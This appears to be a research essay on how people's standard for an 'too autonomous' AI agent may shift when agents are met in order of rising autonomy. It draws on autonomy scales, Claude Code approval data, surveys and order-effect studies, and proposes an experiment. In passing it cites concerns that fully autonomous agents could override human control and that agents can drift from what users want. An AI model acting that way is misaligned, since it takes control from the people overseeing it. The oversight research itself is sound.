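Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Some later scales have ten levels and others have five, because the autonomy of these systems doesn't divide into a fixed number of steps.

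*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. It describes five levels and applies each to the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, keeping the model and its tools the same.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
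| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes pages |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, and they divide the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks for feedback on its plan, sources and direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and asks only for things like passwords and approval of important actions |
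| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or shut it down |

At level 3, the agent may ask the user what format the final report should take. At level 4, it has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm, offering other formats if the user says no.

An agent could fall between one whose user is a consultant and one whose user is an approver. One such agent might offer five formats and recommend none, the next might offer five and recommend one, and another might offer only two. Someone could reasonably hesitate over which role the user has. Counting how often an agent consults its user would not settle whether it is too autonomous. People might agree that it does so on 10 of every 100 decisions and still disagree about whether 10 is enough, just as they can disagree about whether 11 siblings are "many".

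Autonomy also has more than one dimension. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent's impact separately from its oversight. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can only run calculations but does so all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but asks for feedback before using them. The first is more autonomous by their definition, but many people would probably worry more about the second. A sorites series of AI systems therefore needs to hold the tools and the task constant, as this report's example does.

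The names of autonomy levels can be misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists two scales that use "consultant" differently. On one, the consultant is the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it, and on the other it is the user, who advises an agent that takes the initiative.

A person can approve a decision without really making it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one option in decisions with more than one reasonable answer, and the analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. These analysts were in charge on a scale based on who gives approval, but the agent had a large influence on what they chose.

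### A fixed line or a rising limit

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose systems near the top of the autonomy scale, which can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people have set in advance. They argue that such systems could override human control, and prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

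Mitchell and colleagues also hold that autonomy lies on a sliding scale and that risk grows with it. They can still consistently draw a line, just as a speed limit is useful even though driving just above it is hardly more dangerous than driving just below it. But their line depends on a vague phrase, "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that may run only ten approved commands is clearly constrained, and approving one more makes little difference, yet an agent that may run any command is not constrained in this way. Claude Code already writes and runs code, so whether it crosses the line depends on how much its users' permission settings still restrict it.

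Feng and colleagues would instead let agents gain autonomy gradually, under outside supervision. They propose that an independent body test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent or giving it new tools, but the review could be quicker if the change is minor and the body approved the previous version.

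The quicker review is risky because many minor changes can add up to a large one that nobody has examined as a whole. The stated maximum protects against this only if reviewers apply the same standard throughout, and nobody has tested whether judging agents in order of increasing autonomy would shift that standard.

### Claude Code users

Automatic approval rises from 20 per cent among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent among users with about 750. The increase is gradual, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that trust builds steadily. Users had some reason for that trust, since Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

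However, the curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a user had to average about five a day. People at the right-hand end of the curve are therefore unusually heavy users and may have differed from the others from the start.

This alone could produce a rise of the same size. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always let the agent act without approval and the other 80 never do. If 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 become heavy users, the share who always let it do so rises from 20 per cent of new users to 43 per cent of heavy users, although nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic could check for this by looking at how often the people who eventually reached 750 sessions let the agent act without approval in their first 50.

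The tasks may have changed as well. Among businesses and developers who build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so someone who moves on to longer projects may stop doing it without changing their opinion of how much autonomy is acceptable.

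Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. We would expect fewer interruptions if people had stopped caring what the agent did. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action beforehand. But harder tasks might also lead to more interruptions.

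Default settings also complicate these figures. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting, so some of the rise may come from people discovering that they could change it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would no longer start with manual approval. Unapproved actions could therefore increase after that date even if nobody's views had changed.

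### Surveys of accepted autonomy

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 software developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work. The researchers sorted the 1,535 answers into five levels, by the most autonomy the developer would accept. In 74 per cent of answers, the developer wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect. In another 10 per cent, the developer would let the AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in the remaining 16 per cent, the developer accepted full automation.

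Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy. Those with one standard deviation more experience had 1.29 times the odds of giving up required approval, which would raise a 25 per cent chance to 30 per cent. The type of work made a larger difference. For a developer with a 25 per cent chance of giving up approval for coding and similar work, the estimates imply a 36 per cent chance for testing and security, and 10 per cent for work such as mentoring and communication. If a company began to use AI mainly for testing, its developers would therefore accept more autonomy on average, even if their views on each task stayed the same.

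The survey took place only once, so it cannot show that experience changed anyone's views. Developers who were already willing to give AI more freedom may have used it more. Choudhuri and colleagues accounted for differences in risk tolerance and enthusiasm for technology, but the developers may have differed in other ways.

Repeated surveys can show whether average attitudes change. JD Power (2026) has measured Americans' comfort with fully self-driving vehicles since 2019. In April 2026, 16 per cent of 2,898 vehicle owners were comfortable sharing the road with driverless semi-trucks. But a rise in comfort from one survey to the next would be hard to interpret, because the vehicles may have become safer or different kinds of people may have answered. People may also picture an experimental prototype when asked about a "self-driving vehicle" in one year, and an ordinary taxi a few years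 later.

Asking about fixed situations would reduce this last problem. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a survey that asks how far an AI agent should take the lead in each of a set of scenarios from work and everyday life. If researchers asked the same people about the same scenarios every year, changes in the tasks or the sample could not explain a shift in the answers. The shift could still occur because people had learned that the agents had improved.

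### Driverless cars before and after a ride

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, and 71 per cent said not too comfortable or not at all comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had already ridden in one, 40 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not.

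The large gap doesn't show that riding made people comfortable. About 7 in 100 adults were extremely or very comfortable, and about 2 of those 7 had taken a ride. The figures would be the same if those 2 had been comfortable before their first ride. In a similar comparison with the same weakness, the TBD National Center found that, among 8,567 people, those who had ridden were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone.

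JD Power (2024) reported that 76 per cent of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in self-driving vehicles, compared with 20 per cent of the general population. Among people who lived in a city with robotaxis but had never taken one, the figure was 34 per cent. Some of them may have gained confidence by watching the cars drive safely. But companies choose which cities to start in, and people there may already have been more open to the technology.

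IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Taxi Concerns Revealed by JD Power Survey* comes closer to comparing the same people before and after. Of those who had taken a robotaxi, 47 per cent said they gained trust during the ride, 51 per cent said their trust stayed the same, and 2 per cent said they lost trust. If these reports are accurate, selection can't be the whole explanation, because nearly half of the riders gained trust. But riders were recalling their earlier trust, and the people most afraid of the cars had never taken a ride. We would also expect people to gain trust after a safe ride in which they learned something about the car.

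### Learned trust and a moved boundary

A person who has learned to trust a system expects fewer mistakes from it. A person whose boundary has moved accepts something they would earlier have called too autonomous, even though they expect the same number of mistakes. In a simple model, someone allows an agent to act without approval if

n × p ≤ T

where n is the number of actions it takes in a day, p is the person's estimate of the chance that any one action goes wrong, and T is the number of mistakes a day that they will tolerate.

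Suppose the agent takes 100 actions a day and a new user expects 2 per cent of them to go wrong. That is two mistakes a day, and the user tolerates only one, so they insist on approving the actions.

| | Expected mistakes per day | Tolerated mistakes per day | Allows unapproved actions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 2 | 1 | No |
| After learning to trust the agent | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| After the boundary has moved | 2 | 2 | Yes |

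The last two rows lead to the same behaviour, so researchers cannot distinguish them using only a record of what people approve. They would need to ask the same users, early and late, how many mistakes they expect and how many they would accept. Comparing those expectations with the agent's actual error rate would also show whether the users' trust was justified.

Learned trust is usually reasonable. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that it makes sense to rely more on an AI system after finding it more accurate. There is evidence that people delegate for this reason. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which a robot's competence was the main influence on whether they trusted it with a task.

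Learned trust can develop as a person keeps using the same machine. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a guide robot over three weeks, and some delegated more to it in the later weeks. One said they had learned that when the robot backed up and turned slightly in different directions, it was looking for a way past people. Another delegated completely by the second and third weeks, saying they had grown used to the robot and trusted it more. Growing used to the robot might have shifted the boundary somewhat, but the participants had also learned a good deal about how it behaved.

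People's history with an AI system can affect what they delegate to it without moving the boundary. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which people formed expectations about an AI system early and then revised them too little, so their first few interactions had an outsized influence on what they later delegated. In the model, such people are slow to change p, and T can stay the same.

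*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes another route, through the loss of skill. In its mathematical model, people delegate more when work done with AI turns out better than work done alone, and their own skill declines as they practise less. Their unaided work then gets worse, so the AI looks even better by comparison. The model has two stable outcomes, like the two valleys in the model of "say" and "stay", so two people with the same AI system can end up relying on it to very different degrees depending on where they started. Someone who has lost the skill may let the agent act alone because they can no longer do the work well, while still thinking that it has too much autonomy.

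## Whether rising order would delay the judgment “too autonomous”

AI autonomy has mostly risen in steps, and some researchers recommend this. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents move gradually from assisting people to acting on their own, with people intervening less often once an agent has proved consistent and predictable. Anyone who follows this advice judges AI systems in order of rising autonomy. Whether this order delays the judgment "too autonomous" depends partly on what "delay" means.

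### Later than what?

Rising order can delay the judgment "too autonomous" relative to falling order. Suppose some people start with agents that ask permission for every action and work up, while others start with agents that never ask and work down. If the first group accepts agents that the second calls too autonomous, the result is hysteresis.

A judgment can also come later than it would in random order.

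Finally, a judgment can come later than it would have under the judge's original standard. Someone might approve an agent today that they would have rejected five years ago. People who worry that autonomy will creep up usually mean this kind of delay. Nobody will experience AI progress in falling or random order, but most people had some standard before it began.

The colour-naming experiments compared rising order with falling and random order, but they did not measure people's original standard, which would require showing some people a middle item before any others. This matters because the same person can switch categories early by one comparison and late by another.

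### A judge with a moving standard

The following example is invented, and none of its numbers come from an experiment. Autonomy runs from 1, for an agent that asks permission for everything, to 9, for an agent that never asks. There are 81 agents, each 0.1 above the last. A judge compares each agent with a reference level, r, which is a running average of the agents they have already seen, and calls an agent of autonomy x too autonomous if

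x − w·r > c

Here w is the influence of the earlier agents, and c is how far an agent may exceed the weighted reference level. Let w be 0.4 and c be 3. After judging each agent, the judge updates the average r, giving the new agent a weight of 0.2 and the old average a weight of 0.8.

In rising order, r trails behind x. The gap between them stops growing once r rises as fast as x, by 0.1 per agent. Since r rises by a fifth of the gap each time, the gap settles at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The boundary is then where

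x − 0.4(x − 0.5) = 3

which gives 0.6x = 2.8, or x ≈ 4.67. In falling order, r is 0.5 above x, so 0.6x = 3.2 and x ≈ 5.33. In random order, r varies around 5, the average of the whole set, and the boundary averages 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. For a judge who still compares every agent with the fully supervised one, r stays at 1 and the boundary is 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

| Agents the judge has seen | Reference level at the boundary | Boundary |
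| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the fully supervised agent | 1 | 3.4 |
| Rising order | 4.17 | 4.67 |
| Random order | 5 on average | 5 |
| Falling order | 5.83 | 5.33 |

In a laboratory comparison, this judge shows enhanced contrast because they switch earlier in both directions than they do in random order. But in rising order they also accept twelve agents, from 3.5 to 4.6, that they would have rejected at the start. An experimenter who ran only the rising, falling and random series would find that rising order made the judge stricter, and would miss the much larger shift away from the original standard.

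### What the example assumes

For rising order to delay the judgment, earlier agents must influence the judge, but not too much. If w is 0, the boundary is 3 in every order. If w is 0.8, the rising boundary is 13, which is off the scale. The judge would then accept every agent in the series, although at the start they would have rejected any agent above 3.8.

For rising order to delay the judgment, the judge must also start with a low reference level. Someone who has watched many films about independent robots might start at 5. Their original boundary would also be 5, and rising order would lower it to 4.67. In the example, rising order delays the judgment only if the starting level is below 4.17.

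The result for random order depends on which agents are in the set. If the series stopped at 6, the average agent would be at 3.5 and the random boundary at 4.4. The rising boundary would still be at 4.67, so it would be slightly late compared with random order too.

The example leaves out the tendency to repeat the last answer. Suppose the judge needs an extra 0.5 in either direction before changing their answer. The boundary then moves up to 5.5 in rising order and down to 4.5 in falling order, which is hysteresis. The delay, measured from the original standard, grows from about 1.3 to 2.1. So a judge with a low starting level can show a delay whether the laboratory result is hysteresis or enhanced contrast.

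Some evidence suggests that people judge complicated performances against a running average. In *Relatively speaking* (2015), 61 clinicians scored the same videos of first-year doctors in different orders. They gave a borderline performance an average score of 2.96 when it followed a good one, compared with 3.55 when no earlier performance could influence them. The sequence of scores suggested that they were comparing each performance with an average of recent ones.

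However, the judge may not give all earlier cases equal weight in the average. According to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of how examiners judge medical students, examiners blend earlier performances into a standard but rely especially on those they saw early on. This would keep the boundary closer to where it started. If the fully supervised agent kept half the weight in the judge's reference level, the boundary in rising order would be about 3.9 instead of 4.67.

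### Reasons to expect a delay

People may keep giving the answer they gave last time, as most listeners did on their first run from "say" to "stay". Users of AI agents may also keep their answer because they never reconsider the question. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that users expect an agent to behave as it did before, and that this expectation affects what they stop checking and how long they let it run unattended. A permission that never expires can therefore stay in force after the user would no longer grant it.

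The range of systems people know about is also shifting toward greater autonomy. If people judge autonomy as they judged colour in the virtual-reality game, each new, more autonomous agent makes less autonomous ones seem more moderate, even to someone who never uses it.

The mix of agents people encounter is also changing. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less willing to call a middle shade blue. By the same reasoning, people who encounter many highly autonomous agents should become less willing to call a moderately autonomous one too autonomous.

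Only the tendency to repeat an answer is strictly an order effect. Changes in the range and mix of agents would move the boundary even for someone who saw the same agents in random order, so they could greatly delay the judgment relative to the original standard without any hysteresis.

### Reasons to expect an early judgment

Calling something "too autonomous" is a verbal judgment, like naming a colour, and people switched early when they named colours. But the shift was small, and the experimenters measured it only against other orders. So the colour results are evidence against hysteresis, but not against a delay relative to the original standard.

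Expectation could lead people to judge a system "too autonomous" earlier on every comparison, as it may have led people to change colour names earlier in Kalmus's study. Many people have heard that AI systems will become more autonomous, so they may be watching for the point at which to object.

People may also react to a visible jump. In the invented example, if the series reaches 4.5 in steps of 0.1, the reference level r has risen to 4.0, and the judge accepts the agent because 4.5 − 1.6 is only 2.9. If the series instead goes straight from 3.3 to 4.5, r is only 2.9, and the judge calls the same agent too autonomous because 4.5 − 1.16 is 3.34.

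Some changes in autonomy stand out because something happens for the first time, such as an agent spending money without asking. As with the frozen lakes, people could notice a yes/no change like this more easily than a gradual decline in the number of approvals.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on law and AI agents, argues against treating autonomy as a scale. It criticizes the EU AI Act and other frameworks for describing "varying levels of autonomy" because it sees the change to agents as a break in how the systems are built. If people noticed such a break and objected to it, they would draw the line there whatever order the systems were shown in, as in the critical boundary pattern. But users mostly see what an agent does and how often it asks, and both can change gradually even if the engineering changes abruptly.

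Accidents could also counteract a delay. In the dot experiments, feedback reversed the effect of a changing mix, so people who are told when they have missed a blue dot should become more willing to say "blue" as blue dots become common. Caruso and colleagues found that in visual search the shift grew roughly in proportion to the change in how common the targets were. A serious accident with an unsupervised agent is a little like this feedback, because it suggests that people should have objected sooner. It is much less informative, though, since a safe agent can have an accident and an agent with too much autonomy can go for years without one.

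### From colour patches to AI agents

The colour patches differed only in shade, whereas agents differ in several ways at once. Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish two lines that software developers draw. One is where AI goes from making suggestions to producing work, and the other is where the developer's approval becomes optional. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work. They were less willing to make their approval optional for tasks they saw as part of their identity, and more willing for demanding tasks. So a developer could get used to AI that writes code and still object to AI that decides when to release it.

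A shift in one kind of judgment may also carry over only weakly to another. In *Specificity in contrast effects*, people judged whether samples of behaviour came from patients with schizophrenia. Seeing highly disturbed vocabulary definitions strongly affected their judgments of further definitions, but earlier samples had significantly less influence on judgments of a different kind of material. If judgments of autonomy work the same way, years of using coding agents would change what people accept from an agent that manages their savings less than what they accept from coding agents.

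New agents also come out months apart, while colour patches followed one another within seconds. Long gaps probably weaken the tendency to repeat the last answer. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study in which professional essay raters' scores resembled their previous ones less when more time had passed between ratings.

A reference level may last longer than a habit of answering, as people's standard for the weather seemed to in the Twitter study. People also have time to get used to each agent before the next one appears. If the judge in the example used every agent until r had caught up with it, r would be only 0.1 behind the next agent, and the rising boundary would move from 4.67 to 4.93. Slow releases could therefore make hysteresis less likely and lengthen any delay relative to the original standard. But Albrecht and Spektor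 point out that nobody knows whether the shifts found in the laboratory last, so this is partly a guess.

In real life, people don't encounter AI agents in falling order of autonomy, except when a company restores an approval step it had removed. The far end of the series is also missing, since *Defining AI Agents* notes that classifications of AI agents include fully autonomous ones although none are in operation. As with the weather, people's reference level therefore starts near the low end, which is the condition for a delay in the example.

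Unlike a colour patch, an agent can also change while people are using it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes agents whose behaviour drifts from what the user wants because of what they retain from earlier exchanges. By June, an agent that a user approved in January may behave unlike anything the user has approved. The user would then be late to judge it too autonomous because they had not checked it again, even if their standard had stayed the same.

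Institutions judge agents too, and their standards can drift in either direction. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of medical exams in which students went through a series of stations. In one exam, scores rose by an average of 0.88 per cent per station, and in another they fell by 0.14 per cent. These studies did not compare scores for the same performance, so the students may have changed rather than the examiners.

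Institutions have some protections that individuals lack, such as written records and new staff, but they may also have a duty to treat similar cases alike. If a regulator has approved an agent at 4.2, the developer of an agent at 4.3 can reasonably ask for the same treatment. This duty has the same effect as the tendency to repeat the last answer, and it does not weaken over several months.

### What might hold the boundary still

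The evidence on keeping examples in view is mixed. People showed no order effect in the matching task when they could see the end colours, but fixed sabers did not prevent the range effect in Aizenman and colleagues' game.

Examples can also change the standard they are supposed to preserve. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* gave benchmarks to people who rated search dogs. Their average rating for distraction fell from 3.55 to 3.16, while their rating for control hardly changed. The choice of examples therefore partly determines where people draw the line. A borderline agent that people have firmly rejected may be a better example than one from the far end of the scale, because remembering that rejection could stop them from moving the boundary further, as in the protected land example.

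The best evidence for written criteria comes from Yeates and colleagues, who studied an exam taken by 113 medical students. Examiners scored live students and, in between, some videos. The same video followed strong students for some examiners and weak ones for others. The examiners used written prompts to rate specific aspects of each task, and had practised on other videos months earlier. The standard of the preceding students made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment without such detailed criteria, it had made a 31 per cent difference to pass/fail decisions on borderline candidates.

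The exam also differed from the earlier experiments in that examiners already knew the correct diagnosis, so they had less to work out. The preceding students' performances also varied naturally, whereas the experimenters had chosen clearly good and clearly poor ones. The examiners' standard still shifted. On a scale from 6 to 27, they gave the same videos an average of 19.9 points early in a session and 18.6 late in it.

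Zhao and colleagues found order effects among professional essay raters even though the raters used a scale with written criteria. The 88 raters marked 67,500 English essays from a Chinese university entrance exam. The essays reached them in random order, yet they tended to give higher scores when more of their previous nine scores had been high. More experienced raters showed less of this tendency.

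Regular retraining might help over longer periods. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed practitioners who used a written scale to rate how well children were functioning in areas such as school and home. Their total scores correlated with the correct ones at 0.990 after training, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. But the correlation would have stayed the same if all the practitioners had become ten points more lenient on every case. To detect drift in judgments of autonomy, one would have to compare the scores themselves.

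The criteria would also have to measure autonomy rather than capability. According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, which measure how well an agent performs, not how much it involves the user. Feng and colleagues treat the two as separate because a developer can make a very capable agent ask for permission. Choudhuri and colleagues used more specific criteria, sorting developers' answers by whether a person had to approve the AI's work, could veto it or could only watch. When two researchers sorted a sample independently, their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that people can apply such criteria consistently at one time, but not that they would apply them the same way five years later.

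One safeguard is to use judges who have not seen the series. In the example, a newcomer whose reference level is 1 would put the boundary at 3.4. Nobody seems to have tested this safeguard with AI systems, and real newcomers are hard to find because anyone who follows the news has some idea of what current agents do. Newcomers would also know less about how agents fail. It would be more practical to ask a panel about agents that do not exist yet, record its answers and compare later decisions with that original standard. However, people might judge a description more harshly than a working product.

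*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also suggests that it matters whether permission expires or comes up for review when an agent enters a new context. Expiry would force users to decide again, which should counteract the habit of keeping an old answer. But it would not correct a reference level that had risen in the meantime. Warnings and small payments did not stop people's standards from shifting in the dot experiments, so telling reviewers to be consistent is unlikely to be enough.

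### An experiment that would decide the matter

The items could be versions of an agent that answers a person's messages. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* used three, from one that needed approval for every message to one that sent everything automatically. An experimenter could fill the gaps with 21 versions that handle the same 20 messages. The least autonomous would send none without approval, the next would send one, and so on up to all 20. Each version would have the same tools and the same stated error rate, so learned trust could not explain a change in people's answers. People would read a log of the agent's day and say whether it was too autonomous.

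Separate groups would see the versions in rising, falling and random order. Another group would provide the original standard. Each person in that group would read about the fully supervised version and then judge only one version from the middle of the series. With 100 people for each of the seven middle versions, this group would need 700 people.

Everyone would go through the series only once, to avoid lasting effects like those in *How one block of trials influences the next* and to keep people from learning where the series was heading. Because each person would give only one switch point, the ordered groups would have to be large. If the standard deviation of switch points between people were four versions, the experimenter would need about 250 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one version.

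Some people in the rising group would see all 21 versions in one sitting, and others would see one a day for three weeks. A month later, everyone would judge a middle version again, to show whether any shift had lasted.

**Fixed examples.** Another rising group would have two agents in view throughout, one clearly acceptable and one clearly too autonomous. Because people would also learn from these examples how far the series might go, a control group would see the same two agents only once, at the beginning.

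The table shows what each account predicts. A higher boundary means that people accept more autonomy.

| Account | Rising compared with falling order | Rising order compared with original standard | One version a day | Examples in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People repeat their last answer | Higher | Higher | Delay shrinks | Little change |
| The reference level follows recent agents | Lower | Higher | Delay remains | Delay shrinks |
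| People anticipate the change | Lower | Lower | Little change | Early switch shrinks |
| The standard is fixed | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The experiment needs a group of people who judge only one version, because they supply the original standard. A moving reference level and anticipation both predict enhanced contrast, so comparing rising and falling order cannot tell them apart. But they make opposite predictions about how judgments in rising order would compare with the original standard. If people in rising order accepted versions that the single-version group rejected, anticipation could not be the main influence.

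A moving reference level and a tendency to repeat answers could both be at work. Their effects might cancel out when rising and falling order are compared, yet both would raise the boundary above the original standard. Spacing the versions a day apart would help separate the two effects. As the tendency to repeat answers faded, the rising boundary should drop below the falling one but stay above the original standard. Checking this would require a falling group that also saw one version a day.
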